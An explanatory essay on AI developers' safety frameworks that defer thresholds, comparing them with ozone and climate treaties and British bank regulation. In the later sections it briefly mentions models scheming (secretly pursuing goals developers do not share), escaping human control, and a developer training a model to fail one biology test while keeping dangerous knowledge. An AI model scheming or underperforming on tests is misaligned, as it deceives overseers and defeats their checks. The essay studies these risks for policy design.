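# Safety frameworks that fix principles first and set thresholds later

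## What is a phased safety framework?

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess severe risks from its most capable models and decide what safeguards those models need. These risks include help with building biological weapons, cyberattacks on vital infrastructure, and AI systems that escape human control. Safeguards are measures that reduce such risks, such as filters that block dangerous requests and tight security around a model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work, which a thief could copy).

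Companies give these documents different titles. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with a published framework, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

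Most of these frameworks are phased to some degree. They fix goals and principles now and leave some operational terms to a later stage. A deferred term is a threshold, safeguard, test or procedure that a company says it will specify later. Companies usually defer terms because the rules concern systems nobody has built yet. Anthropic (2023) modelled its "AI safety levels" (ASLs) on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories, but noted that the higher ASLs would cover models that did not yet exist, whereas even the highest biosafety levels cover existing pathogens. It described the resulting work as "building the airplane while flying it".

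### From proposal to legal requirement

METR, then called ARC Evals, and the researcher Paul Christiano developed the idea. Anthropic (2023) was the first company to adopt it, and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach when it announced its policy on 19 September 2023. METR published the general recipe, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), a week later. METR wanted each developer to state which capabilities would make further scaling unsafe, how it would test for them, and what protections they would require. The developer should also say whether it was prepared to pause if protections lagged, and how others could verify its compliance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) followed on 18 December.

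One reason for a company to bind itself this way is that people who disagree about the danger can accept the same conditional promise. Someone who expects dangerous models soon can expect precautions soon, while someone who thinks the worry is overblown commits to little more than testing. METR made this argument in 2023. It also hoped that voluntary policies would serve as practice for regulation, since it did not expect voluntary promises alone to contain the risks. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, emphasizes that the problem is new. Its report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) says that conventional risk management may be inadequate for some severe risks, and that developers have to prepare for capabilities that have not yet emerged.

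At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated one during 2025. Lawmakers have also adopted the idea, most directly in California, where Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework.

### One commitment, six parts

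Most frameworks are built around if-then commitments. In an if-then commitment, a company promises that if a model reaches a threshold, meaning a stated level of capability or risk, the company will have stated safeguards in place or stop work. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop the idea, explained it at length in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His main example, which concerns chemical and biological weapons, has separate parts that a company could write, or leave blank, one at a time.

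The *goal* is to stop expert advice on weapons from reaching people who lack the expertise. A model reaches the *threshold* when it can advise a malicious amateur well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Karnofsky roughly defined a substantial chance as above 10 per cent, and the amateur as someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant training.

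The *test* is harder, because nobody can run the ideal experiment of giving such people the model and seeing whether they build a weapon. A company could instead give volunteers harmless laboratory tasks that resemble the hardest steps, but that is slow and expensive. Most testing in 2024 used a cheaper method, which was to ask the model chemistry and biology questions that are easier than the real task. A poor score on these questions gives some reassurance, but a good score is much less informative because a model that can answer exam questions may still give bad advice in the lab.

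The *safeguards* in Karnofsky's example must reliably prevent determined users from getting the advice out of the model and make it highly unlikely that terrorists obtain the weights. The *response if the safeguard is missing* is that the developer should not deploy or even store the model, which in practice means pausing development at the first warning signs. The *decision-maker* is the person or body who judges whether the model has reached the threshold and whether the safeguards suffice. In OpenAI's beta, this was the chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group, and the board could reverse the decision.

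Judging whether safeguards "suffice" implicitly requires another threshold, for how much remaining risk is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum describes a sequence in which developers first ask whether a model has a dangerous capability, then whether the risk that remains with safeguards in place is low enough to release the model or train it further. A company can define the capability in detail without defining "low enough".

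Each of these parts can be finished or unfinished independently of the others, as the two earliest frameworks show.

| Part | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Written: prevent harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars | Written: prevent harm on a similar scale |
| Threshold | Written for the next level of capability (ASL-3), deferred for the level above (ASL-4) | Written for four risk areas, with a warning that the levels were speculative |
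| Test | Written for autonomous replication (50% success on listed tasks), in development for biological weapons | Deferred: sample tests with "X%" where the scores belong |
| Safeguard | Written for ASL-3 | Written as a result (remaining risk no higher than "medium" at release), with the measures left open |
| Decision-maker | A designated officer oversees execution; the board approves changes | Chief executive or delegate; the board may reverse |
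| Response if the safeguard is missing | Pause training or delay deployment | No release; at the highest risk level, no further development |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework described its risk thresholds in words but had placeholders where the test scores should be. It rated a model "high" for weapons risk, for instance, if the model gave anyone with an introductory biology course enough help to create a threat, but a reader could not tell what test result would earn that rating. A critic called the document underspecified for this reason in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum.

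Google DeepMind's first framework had a different gap. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, the company listed thresholds and possible safeguards but did not match them, so even if a model crossed a clearly defined threshold, outsiders would not know which safeguards would follow.

### Until a date, until an event, or until further notice

Deferred terms also differ in when they fall due. Some companies set a date, as the sixteen at Seoul did when they gave themselves until the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, to produce their frameworks. Other dates are vaguer. OpenAI's *Paris Summit Update on Voluntary Commitments* (2025) promised refined thresholds "later this year", which gave the company until the end of December. A date lets anyone see whether a company is late and complain if it is, but a dangerous model may arrive before the rule is due.

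A company can instead tie the deadline to an event, usually a step in its own development work. Anthropic did not define ASL-4 in 2023, but it committed to defining it before first training a model at ASL-3, the level below. According to METR, Magic, a developer of coding models, promised detailed tests before deploying its frontier models. These deadlines arrive sooner when the technology advances faster. But they depend on somebody noticing the event and admitting to it, and Anthropic itself would run the tests that showed whether a model had reached ASL-3.

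Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of training effort that counts better methods as well as more hardware), and also every three months. The tests were designed to trigger before a model reached the level of real concern. Anthropic also wrote a default rule for what happens if nobody has settled the deferred term by the time it is needed. If a model came close to the next level, Anthropic would not resume training until it had defined that level and put the matching security in place. Under such a rule, the company bears the consequences if the term is still undefined.

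Anthropic was clearer about when its commitment was due than about what it had to deliver. In one passage of the policy, it promised "ASL-4 evaluations"; in another, it promised a definition of ASL-4 capabilities and the tests for them. In its announcement, the company went further and said it would write the ASL-4 measures (the safeguards). These commitments involve different amounts of work, and an event-based deadline cannot settle which one was due.

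Finally, a company can defer without setting a deadline, which means it can never be late. Google DeepMind did this when it said it intended to match safeguards to thresholds in a later version of its framework.

### Gaps, discretion and amendments

When a company defers a term, it acknowledges that something is missing and says it intends to supply it, so critics can ask about it even if the deferral is vague. Discretionary language, such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", is harder to spot. It leaves the decision open even though the term is written, and because nothing appears to be missing, no future version is due to make the wording firmer. xAI, in a passage that METR quotes, introduces the thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize" to manage risk. OpenAI's beta is a milder case. It committed the company to hardened security for any model at "high" risk, then listed the steps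 this "might require", including tighter limits on who could access the weights.

A finished term that the company can later amend differs from a deferred term because it is binding now, even if it may change next year. Nearly every framework has a review clause, which sets out when, how and by whom the document will be revised or completed. Anthropic required its board to approve changes, after consultation with a separate body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and undertook to record each change in the policy before acting on it. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* still calls the company's framework "a living document".

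If a company can raise a threshold in the week a model reaches it, the written number constrains the company hardly more than "as appropriate" would. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed a version of this. If a model triggered a test and the company concluded that the test had been too cautious, it could write a new one, but it had to update the published policy before training continued. Outsiders could then at least see that the test had changed.

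### The same promise, written three ways

The example below shows how much these choices matter to someone outside the company. It gives three versions of the same promise, with invented wording and numbers. The first is a full rule.

> *[Invented wording]* The company will give volunteers with a science degree but no laboratory experience six months to complete harmless tasks that mimic the hardest steps in making a biological weapon. If more than 10 per cent succeed with the model's help, and fewer than 5 per cent of a control group succeed without it, the company will not release the model until an outside team has failed to get weapons advice from it in 300 hours of trying, and an outside auditor has confirmed that the weights are secure against criminal groups. The chief safety officer will decide whether the model meets these conditions and publish the decision, with the trial results,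 within 14 days of the trial's end. If the safeguards are not ready, the company will stop training more capable models.

An outsider can check whether the decision appeared on time, whether the reported success rates cross the line, and whether the outside team and the auditor did their work. It is harder to tell whether the company ran the trial well. That calls for a risk report, a periodic document in which a developer argues with evidence how large the risks from its models are, or an external review, in which people outside the company assess its compliance, evidence or conclusions. The rule might also be a bad one, even if the company follows it exactly. The harmless tasks may be a poor substitute for the dangerous ones, or 10 per cent may be far too high.

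The same promise with a dated deferral is shorter.

> *Invented wording:* The company will not release a model that could give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon unless strong safeguards are in place. By 30 June 2027, it will publish the test, the threshold score, the required safeguards and the name of the person who decides.

On 1 July 2027, anyone can check whether the document has been published and contains the four items. Until then, outsiders can check almost nothing, because the company decides what "serious" and "strong" mean. The company could change that by adding a default rule: "Until then, the company will release no model that scores higher than its current one on its published biology tests." Outsiders could then compare the two models' scores, and the company would have a commercial reason to finish the document early.

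With an open deferral, little is left.

> *(Invented wording)* The company will not release a model that could give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon unless appropriate safeguards are in place. It intends to specify tests and safeguards in a future version of this policy, as the science matures.

Outsiders can check each new version for the promised detail, but the company has no deadline for supplying it, so it never clearly breaks its promise. If it releases a worrying model in the meantime, it can argue that the model's help was not serious or that the safeguards were appropriate.

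The full rule is not necessarily the best of the three. Karnofsky warned in the Carnegie Endowment paper that many of the tests and safeguards of 2024 could look ill-conceived within a year or two. A company that had written them into a detailed rule would then have to follow a bad test or explain why it had dropped one. Waiting can let a company learn more before it sets thresholds, but a dangerous model could also arrive before it has set any. Under what conditions does deferral lead to better rules rather than to no rules at all?

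## How has the design worked in treaties and regulation?

Governments wrote phased agreements long before AI developers did. Since the 1970s, they have often addressed environmental problems with a framework convention, a general treaty that sets a goal and leaves the numbers to later treaties called protocols.

States first adopt the convention, which commits them to a broad aim and to research, monitoring and reporting. The convention creates a regular meeting of all member states, called the conference of the parties, and a secretariat to prepare its work. Scientists report to the conference on how the problem is developing. When enough members are willing, they negotiate a protocol with specific limits and dates. Each state then decides whether to ratify the protocol, meaning to accept it as binding, usually with its parliament's consent. A state can refuse the protocol and still belong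 to the convention.

*Protocols for the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (2000) explains the main attraction of this method: states do not have to settle every issue in one document, and they may make more progress by dividing the obligations into smaller pieces. But the paper describes the later protocols only as a "possibility". Taylor and Bettcher, in *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, described the method to health officials as legally binding and incremental. World Health Organization members adopted the tobacco convention in 2003. They adopted their first protocol, against smuggling, in 2012, and it came into force in 2018.

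The method's best-known success is the protection of the ozone layer, and its best-known struggle is climate change.

| Year | Agreement | What governments fixed | What they left for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Vienna Convention (ozone) | Cooperation on research and monitoring | All limits on chemicals |
| 1987 | Montreal Protocol | A 50% cut in five CFCs by the late 1990s, and a freeze on three halons | Further cuts, other chemicals, the procedure for dealing with violations |
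| 1990 | London changes | An end to those CFCs by 2000, limits on more chemicals, a fund for poorer countries | Limits on the first CFC substitutes |
| 1992 | Copenhagen changes | An end to CFCs in richer countries by 1996, limits on those substitutes | Later substitutes (HFCs, added in 2016) |
| 1992 | UN climate convention | Prevention of "dangerous" interference with the climate | The meaning of "dangerous", binding limits, the voting rule |
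| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol | Limits for industrialized countries for 2008–2012 | Limits after 2012, detailed rules on trading and compliance |
| 2010 | Cancún Agreements | A goal of less than 2°C of warming | Each country's share of the effort |
| 2015 | Paris Agreement | "Well below" 2°C, with new national pledges every five years | The size of each pledge, most of the detailed rules |

### Ozone: from research to a phase-out

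Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) from refrigerators and spray cans and halons from fire extinguishers destroy the ozone layer, which shields life on the ground from ultraviolet light. Before they met in Vienna in March 1985, governments had tried and failed to agree on limits for CFCs. The United States and its allies wanted to ban most uses of CFCs in sprays, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity. The Vienna Convention therefore required "appropriate measures" without saying what they were. But the governments also passed a resolution to reopen the talks and aim for a protocol in 1987.

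Negotiators signed the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) on 16 September of that year, thirty months after the Vienna Convention. The convention came into force only on 22 September 1988, according to the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1993), so the negotiators had agreed on numbers before the general treaty had legal effect. They had also agreed on them before anyone had shown conclusively that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole, which British researchers had reported in May 1985.

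The limits set in 1987 were too weak to stop the damage, and the protocol's most useful feature was its procedure for changing them. Expert panels assess the science, the environmental effects and the available technology at least every four years, starting in 1990. Based on these assessments, the parties may decide to cut a listed chemical further or faster. The secretariat must circulate any proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. If the parties can't reach consensus, a two-thirds majority can adopt the change, although under the 1987 text that majority also had to account for at least half of the parties' total consumption. Under the rule reproduced in *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*, the decision binds every party six months after formal notice, including those that voted against it, without ratification by national parliaments.

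Such a change is called an adjustment, and it works only for chemicals already on the list. To add a new chemical, the parties must amend the Montreal Protocol, and an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. The parties used both routes in London on 29 June 1990. According to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the adjustments came into force for all parties on 7 March 1991, a little over eight months later. The amendment came into force in August 1992.

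The parties kept using the faster route, agreeing on more adjustments in Copenhagen in November 1992 that became binding on 22 September 1993. The *Montreal Protocol Handbook* printed the new text in place of the 1987 wording. Another round, agreed in December 1995, took effect the following August (United Nations, *Adoption of Adjustments*, 1996). By 1996, less than nine years after the signing in Montreal, a promise to halve the use of CFCs had become a near-total ban in richer countries.

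Even here, the parties settled one deferred term late. The protocol required them to approve a procedure for dealing with violations at their first meeting, in 1989. They adopted a provisional version in 1990 and a final one in 1992.

It is also hard to know how much credit the drafting deserves. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, attributed much of the American leadership on ozone to the big US producers' quick development of acceptable substitutes for CFCs, which gave companies such as DuPont a reason to lobby for controls. *Using Trade Provisions to Make Environmental Agreements More Dynamic* gives more of the credit to the treaty, because its limits made the substitutes lucrative and companies that had once opposed the treaty then pressed for stricter limits. The protocol also barred members from importing the listed chemicals from non-members, which gave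 outsiders a reason to join. The same paper cites a study that disputes whether this mattered, but 151 more states joined after the protocol came into force in 1989.

### Climate: eighteen years without a number

The UN climate convention of 1992 set the goal of stabilizing greenhouse gases at a level that would prevent "dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system". It did not specify that level or how much warming would be dangerous, and it did not assign anyone to decide or set a date for the decision. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments, said in 2001 that science could inform the decision but that the decision was a value judgment. Governments mentioned a limit of 2°C in a political accord in Copenhagen in 2009 and formally adopted it in Cancún in December 2010, eighteen years after setting the goal.

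Other parts of the convention did have dates, with mixed results. Industrialized countries had accepted a loose aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000, and the conference of the parties had to review at its first session whether this was adequate. At that session, in Berlin in 1995, the parties concluded that the aim was inadequate and gave themselves until 1997 to negotiate something stronger. The negotiations produced the Kyoto Protocol on time. But a second review, due by the end of 1998, ended without agreement, and the parties carried it over from one agenda to the next for decades.

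The convention also required the conference to adopt rules of procedure at that first session. The parties could not agree on a voting rule, and thirty years later they still had none, so they have to decide by consensus. Although the deferred rule had a deadline and a responsible body, some members had little reason to settle it, because consensus suited any country that wanted to block decisions.

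The Kyoto Protocol shows how much slower this made the climate regime. It came into force in 2005, more than seven years after its adoption, and the United States never ratified it. Its limits covered only 2008 to 2012. In Doha in December 2012, the parties agreed on a second round, to run until the end of 2020. Because this was an amendment, three-quarters of the parties had to ratify it, and it came into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered.

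In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments gave up on negotiating each country's emissions target. Each country now writes its own pledge and must submit a new one every five years. The agreement says that each new pledge will go further than the last. Every five years, the parties also review their progress together. In *Making the Paris Agreement*, Allan, Roger and colleagues credit the agreement with ending years of gridlock. But *Using Trade Provisions* cites it as an example of broad membership combined with modest obligations. Global emissions were still rising in 2024.

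Climate change was also a harder problem than ozone depletion. A handful of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they soon had substitutes to sell. Every economy depended on fossil fuels, and in 1992 there was no cheap replacement. Thompson, in *Rational Design in Motion*, calls flexibility the most important feature of the climate regime and examines how far uncertainty explains it. Better drafting might have produced a temperature goal sooner, but giving up coal would still have been expensive.

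### Does a soft start lead to deeper commitments?

Two famous cases cannot show which outcome is typical, so George Downs and his colleagues compared a larger number of treaties. They were testing a theory they called transformational, in which states that join an undemanding agreement learn from the experience, come to value its goals and gradually accept stricter obligations. The theory's supporters recommend admitting nearly every state, starting with few specific targets or timetables, making decisions almost unanimously, and dealing with violations through negotiation rather than penalties.

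Downs set out the results in his 1998 article, and he, Kyle Danish and Peter Barsoom made the full case in *The Transformational Model of International Regime Design* (2000). They began with fifty multilateral environmental agreements in force that the United States had signed. Fourteen had all four recommended features when states signed them. Another seven, which Downs called sequential agreements, had started with fewer members and much stronger enforcement, then admitted more states over time.

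The researchers scored each agreement on depth of cooperation, which they defined as how much states' behaviour had changed since they signed. The median sequential agreement scored 53 per cent higher than the median transformational one, and nearly a third of the transformational agreements appeared to have achieved nothing. The difference in scores remained after the researchers allowed for the number of members, which matters because a few like-minded states can usually agree on more than a large group can. Strict rules did not keep new members away from the sequential agreements, whose membership grew by an average of 308 per cent.

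That last figure is less impressive than it looks, since a treaty that grows from six members to twenty-four has grown by 300 per cent. The comparison also has more serious weaknesses. It covers only twenty-one agreements, and Downs himself called the depth scale crude. The baseline is behaviour at the time of signing, so a treaty gets credit for changes that would have happened anyway, for example because cleaner technology became cheaper. And states that already intend to act may be the ones that write strict treaties.

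The fourteen agreements shared four features, and a lack of early targets was only one of them. The test therefore cannot show whether they stalled because they started without targets or because nearly every member had to approve each later step. A treaty that started without targets but allowed a two-thirds vote to add them would not fit the transformational model. The Montreal Protocol allowed such a vote to tighten its existing targets. The results are evidence against combining a start without targets with vetoes and weak enforcement, but they are much weaker evidence about deferral alone.

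Later researchers have studied larger sets of treaties to find out which ones change. *Using Trade Provisions* covers 647 environmental agreements concluded between 1945 and 2015. Treaties that restrict trade tend to have more amendments and attract more new members, as one would expect if trade restrictions create businesses that profit from stricter rules. The number of amendments varies widely. Parties have amended the 1946 whaling convention 70 times but have never amended the 1973 agreement on polar bears. Laurens et al. (2023), in *Checking for Updates*, studied 371 agreements and found that parties more often revise those with a collective decision-making body and a written amendment procedure. *Using Trade Provisions* treats such features as making change possible but not causing it.

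These later studies temper the pessimism, but they count amendments and members, whereas Downs and his colleagues tried to estimate how far governments had changed their behaviour. An agreement can be amended many times and still do little for the environment. Amendments are not especially common either. Belanger and Morin (2024), in *Treaty amendment procedures*, report that since 2010 states have concluded about 17 new environmental agreements a year and amended about seven.

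Downs also argued that negotiators often choose vague terms because they cannot agree but want the political benefit of a signed treaty. If so, later talks will run into the same disagreement, and the terms can stay vague. This explanation fits the climate convention's voting rule better than the early ozone talks, where new evidence and new products changed what governments and companies wanted. Deferring a decision is more likely to work when negotiators are waiting for information than when they are covering up conflicting interests.

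### Principles without numbers: British banks before and after 2008

National regulators can also start with broad principles, and unlike most treaty bodies, they have the power to punish. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised British banks and insurers until 2013, had eleven general principles. One required a firm to "maintain adequate financial resources", and another required it to treat its customers fairly. The FSA also had thousands of pages of detailed rules, and by 2007 it wanted to rely on them less. *Making a success of Principles-based regulation* (Black, Hopper and Band, 2007) described a proposed "significant shift" towards the broad principles. Firms would work out for themselves how to meet them, and supervisors would judge the results.

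Julia Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, examined this approach in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (2008), as the financial crisis peaked. She explained that supporters thought it would be flexible and leave room for innovation, while critics thought it was lax. She also identified several paradoxes that could undermine it. Principles need enforcement to be credible, but if a regulator punishes firms for reasonable readings of a vague principle, firms will demand detailed rules and the principles will fall out of use. Principles can also create trust between regulator and firm, but they work well only where that trust already exists.

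The bank Northern Rock had already shown the danger. It depended heavily on short-term borrowing from other financial institutions, and when that market froze in 2007 it had to ask the Bank of England for help. In September its customers queued to withdraw their savings. In practice, the bank's managers had decided what counted as "adequate" resources until a supervisor objected. The FSA's own auditors later found that supervisors had allowed up to three years between full assessments of the bank and had not drawn up a plan to reduce its risks.

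Precise rules would not necessarily have saved Northern Rock. Weeks before the run, it announced a higher dividend after the FSA let it use a new method under the Basel rules, the detailed international formulas for how much capital a bank must hold. Those formulas did not measure the bank's immediate problem, a shortage of cash. Black (2010), in *The rise, fall and fate of principles based regulation*, observed that the crisis had badly damaged the reputation of principles but that detailed rules had not done much better.

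The FSA responded by supervising banks more intensively. Its chief executive, Hector Sants, said in 2009 that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". But the principles stayed in force, and enforcing them could have large effects. British banks had sold millions of customers unsuitable insurance on their loans, and the FSA relied partly on its general principles when it required the banks to handle complaints and pay compensation. The banks argued in court that they should not have to pay where they had followed the detailed rules. They lost in 2011, and compensation eventually passed £38 billion.

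### Conditions for success

A deadline helped when it came with a specific task. The 1985 resolution set 1987 as the target for a protocol, and at the Berlin conference the parties gave themselves two years to negotiate Kyoto. They set no date for defining "dangerous", and it stayed undefined for eighteen years. But the parties missed the deadlines for the voting rule and the second climate review without consequence.

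When a framework leaves a term unfinished, a named body has to be responsible for completing it and have a way to decide. The climate conference was responsible for the voting rule, but any determined minority could block a decision. No body was responsible for defining "dangerous", because the scientists regarded the question as political and the convention did not require the politicians to answer it.

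Independent evidence mattered most where it fed directly into a decision. In the ozone regime, the parties formally base adjustments on expert assessments made on a fixed schedule, so they have a regular occasion to act on new findings. The climate regime had at least as much science, but for years its parties had no comparable procedure for using it to tighten limits. The FSA had the power to act but too little information about what Northern Rock was doing.

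Who benefits from delay depends on the default, meaning what applies if the parties fail to agree. If the parties to the Montreal Protocol had agreed on nothing after 1987, the protocol's original cuts would still have applied. When the parties to the Kyoto Protocol failed to bring a second round of limits into force, their binding limits lapsed, so countries that disliked limits lost nothing by waiting. In finance, the default was the firm's own reading of the principle.

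The clearest difference between the two environmental regimes is how easily their numbers can be changed. An ozone adjustment could bind all parties in about eight months, while the Doha amendment took eight years to enter into force. Easy revision matters most when the first numbers are likely to be wrong, as the Montreal numbers were.

These conditions come from a few cases and are not a tested formula. The ozone regime met most of them, but it also faced an easier problem. Parties that already want to act can more easily agree on a deadline or an expert panel, so what looks like good design may partly reflect their willingness.

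### A company has no other parties

The analogy to treaties is weakest for a single AI developer. Treaties start with vague commitments largely because every state can refuse to join, and vagueness makes it easier for reluctant governments to sign. A company writing its own safety framework does not need anyone else's agreement, so it cannot justify vagueness on those grounds, though it can reasonably defer a threshold when it does not yet know how to measure a capability.

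A developer that adopts strict thresholds may lose business to one that does not, a problem that treaties also try to solve. The Montreal Protocol addressed it by binding rival producers together and restricting trade with countries that stayed out, but a single company can do neither. The sixteen companies that made commitments at Seoul in 2024 resemble treaty parties more closely, but each still wrote its own thresholds. The nearest precedent for that is the Paris Agreement, under which each country sets its own target and the others can only compare and criticize.

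Treaties and company frameworks also differ in how they can be amended. A party to the Montreal Protocol could not loosen its own limits without the votes of other states. A government can leave a treaty, as Canada left Kyoto, but Canada had to give a year's notice and its withdrawal was public. A company that can change its framework with a board vote can tighten or loosen a threshold faster than any treaty body. Anthropic's 2023 rule that it must publish a change before acting on it gives outsiders notice but no vote. The Paris Agreement says a country may change its pledge at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition". A company could write a similar rule for itself, allowing quick changes to stricter terms but requiring long notice for weaker ones. However, it could later delete that rule unless someone outside the company had the power to stop it.

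## When does it pay to leave thresholds until later?

Lawmakers face a similar choice when they regulate driving. They can set a limit of 70 miles per hour, or they can require people to drive at a reasonable speed and let a court decide afterwards what was reasonable. Legal scholars call the first a rule and the second a standard.

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the law professor Louis Kaplow (1992) treated the choice between the two as a question of when to gather information. To regulate speeding, for example, somebody has to find out which speeds are dangerous. If the law is a rule, the lawmaker does that work before anyone drives. Under a standard, each driver has to guess what a court would accept, and the court does the work after an accident. Rules therefore tend to take more work to write than standards, but less to follow and enforce.

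Whether a rule or a standard is cheaper depends largely on how often the question comes up. If researching a rule costs 100, and each case costs 10 more to settle under a standard, the rule pays for itself after ten cases. Millions of people drive, so a speed limit is worth researching in advance. When conduct is rare or varies from case to case, a lawmaker could spend a lot on rules that nobody needs.

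On this reasoning, an AI developer that expects only one or two models a year to come near a dangerous threshold can sensibly judge each one as it arrives. A threshold shared by a dozen developers would justify much more research, since all of them would use it.

Kaplow also separated the timing of a law from its level of detail. Lawmakers can write a detailed rule in advance, and a court can apply a standard crudely after the fact. A threshold set early therefore doesn't have to be a single number, but the people setting it may lack the evidence to write a good one, however much detail they include.

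The comparison with driving fails in two ways. First, courts can wait for accidents because no single accident destroys the road system, and drivers take care partly because they expect to pay for the harm they cause. No court could collect the full cost of an engineered pandemic from the company responsible. Second, a court is independent of the driver, whereas a company usually interprets its own safety framework.

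### Why an early threshold may be wrong

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) made a detailed case for waiting. They advised governments to begin with broad principles for the most advanced AI systems, such as a duty to keep risks at an acceptable level, and to add specific rules over time. They thought that a law requiring companies to have safety frameworks should stay abstract "for now", for four reasons. The risks were poorly understood and changing quickly. Attempts to set capability thresholds had barely begun. There were no best practices for testing models for dangerous abilities, and experts disagreed widely about which safeguards each ability required.

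A threshold set early can go wrong when testing methods improve. A model's score depends on elicitation, which means drawing out its abilities with better instructions, software tools or extra training. Good elicitation can raise a score significantly, and the best method differs between models. In January, a company might test models with simple questions and decide that a score of 60 per cent on a biology test signals danger. By June, its engineers may have a technique that raises every model's score by 20 points. If the company adopts the technique, some models it considered harmless in January will score above 60 per cent. If it keeps the old method, criminals who discover the technique can get more out of a model than the test revealed.

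An early threshold can also miss a danger altogether. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* that OpenAI published its first framework when GPT-4 was its latest public model. OpenAI's later models displayed dangerous capabilities that the framework did not cover, such as scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers do not share.

Once a threshold is in force, people aim to meet it. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions during official tests, which Schuett and colleagues cite as a stark case of gaming a rule. An AI developer could similarly train a model to do badly on one named biology test while leaving most of its dangerous knowledge intact.

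Detailed rules can also keep safeguards from improving. For several years, much of the work on making models refuse harmful requests relied on training them with people's ratings of their answers. By 2024, some research suggested that changing how a model represents harmful behaviour internally might work better. A company whose rules prescribed the rating method would have had little reason to look for an alternative.

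The Frontier Model Forum compares AI with nuclear engineering, where experts can often estimate risk from records of how frequently components have failed. AI developers have no such records for catastrophes. Their estimates are mostly qualitative, and the numbers they do give often come from asking experts. The Forum therefore favours frameworks that developers can amend as they learn. It also sees a benefit in conditional promises, which let a company wait to pay for safeguards until a model needs them.

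These arguments justify less delay than they seem to. Schuett and colleagues advised governments to keep the law abstract, partly because companies knew enough to fill in the detail. Under their plan, a company could satisfy a broad legal duty by writing a high-quality safety framework, which would typically contain its own capability thresholds. If the company also left those thresholds until later, neither the law nor the framework would set them.

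The plan also depended on regulators and independent experts watching developers closely, perhaps with officials stationed permanently in the developers' offices, and on governments urgently building up expertise. US nuclear regulators had moved the opposite way, from detailed rules towards principles, but they had started out knowing more than the industry they regulated. AI regulators knew less than developers, and the paper assumed that they could judge a company's safety measures more easily than design them.

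The paper also assumed that developers' interests differ from the public's, but it acknowledged that this could favor either principles or rules, since companies might exploit vague principles or game precise rules. If any of the assumptions were wrong, relying more on rules might be better. The paper recommended specific requirements from the start where people already know what to ask for, such as the information developers should report about their models.

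### The danger may arrive first

Waiting for evidence works best when mistakes are small and correctable. But the Frontier Model Forum says that safety frameworks are especially valuable for risks where harm could be sudden or irreversible and may come without adequate warning. In the worst case, a company that waits would learn where the threshold belongs only from the disaster it should have prevented. Some mistakes also can't be reversed. For example, a company cannot recall a model's weights after it publishes them or a thief copies them.

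A model can also reach a threshold without people agreeing that it has. Pistillo reports criticism that phrases in OpenAI's first framework, such as "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, are too loose to trigger safeguards reliably.

Safeguards also take time to build. A company that has not decided how secure its model weights must be cannot easily hire the staff or redesign the computer systems it will need. If it sets the threshold a week before a model reaches it, the safeguards may be months late.

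### A promise that gets harder to keep

A company that waits to write its biological-weapons threshold until it has a model worth testing will know more about the danger, but it will be writing under pressure. By then it will have spent heavily on training, customers will be waiting and the sales team will have a launch date. A strict threshold would delay a particular product at a cost the company can calculate, while the harm it might prevent is uncertain and would fall mostly on other people.

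Economists call this problem time inconsistency, meaning that the choice that looks best in advance no longer looks best when the moment comes. In an invented example, the company thinks a year before launch that there is a 20 per cent chance that a strict threshold will block a release worth 50, so the expected loss is 10. A credible promise to be strict would win trust worth 15 from regulators and customers, so the company gains 5 overall. A year later, the model is finished and a strict threshold would block it. The company would now lose 50 by being strict, and the trust is still worth only 15, so it does better by writing a lenient threshold.

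Outsiders can work this out too. If they expect the company to be lenient, they will put little trust in its promise to be strict, and the company will never gain the trust worth 15. Managers who sincerely intend to be strict have no way to prove it. They could solve this by setting the threshold a year early, if they could not quietly change it later.

Evidence about dangerous capabilities is often ambiguous, and people with a launch date to meet are likely to find the reassuring interpretation more persuasive, even when they are acting in good faith.

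Competition makes the temptation stronger. If a rival has a similar model ready, a company that delays loses customers as well as time. The company can also argue that holding back would protect nobody, because anyone who wants the dangerous capability can get it from the rival. Sometimes that will be true, so the argument is hard to rule out in advance.

The Frontier Model Forum describes two ways for developers to allow for what others are doing, and both have a drawback. A developer can measure risk against a fixed starting point, such as the world of 2023, but it may fall behind less careful companies. Alternatively, it can count only the risk that its model adds to what is already available. If five companies each release a model that adds 2 units of risk, and each allows itself up to 3, all five stay within their limits while the total rises by 10. The Forum calls this gradual escalation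 "risk creep".

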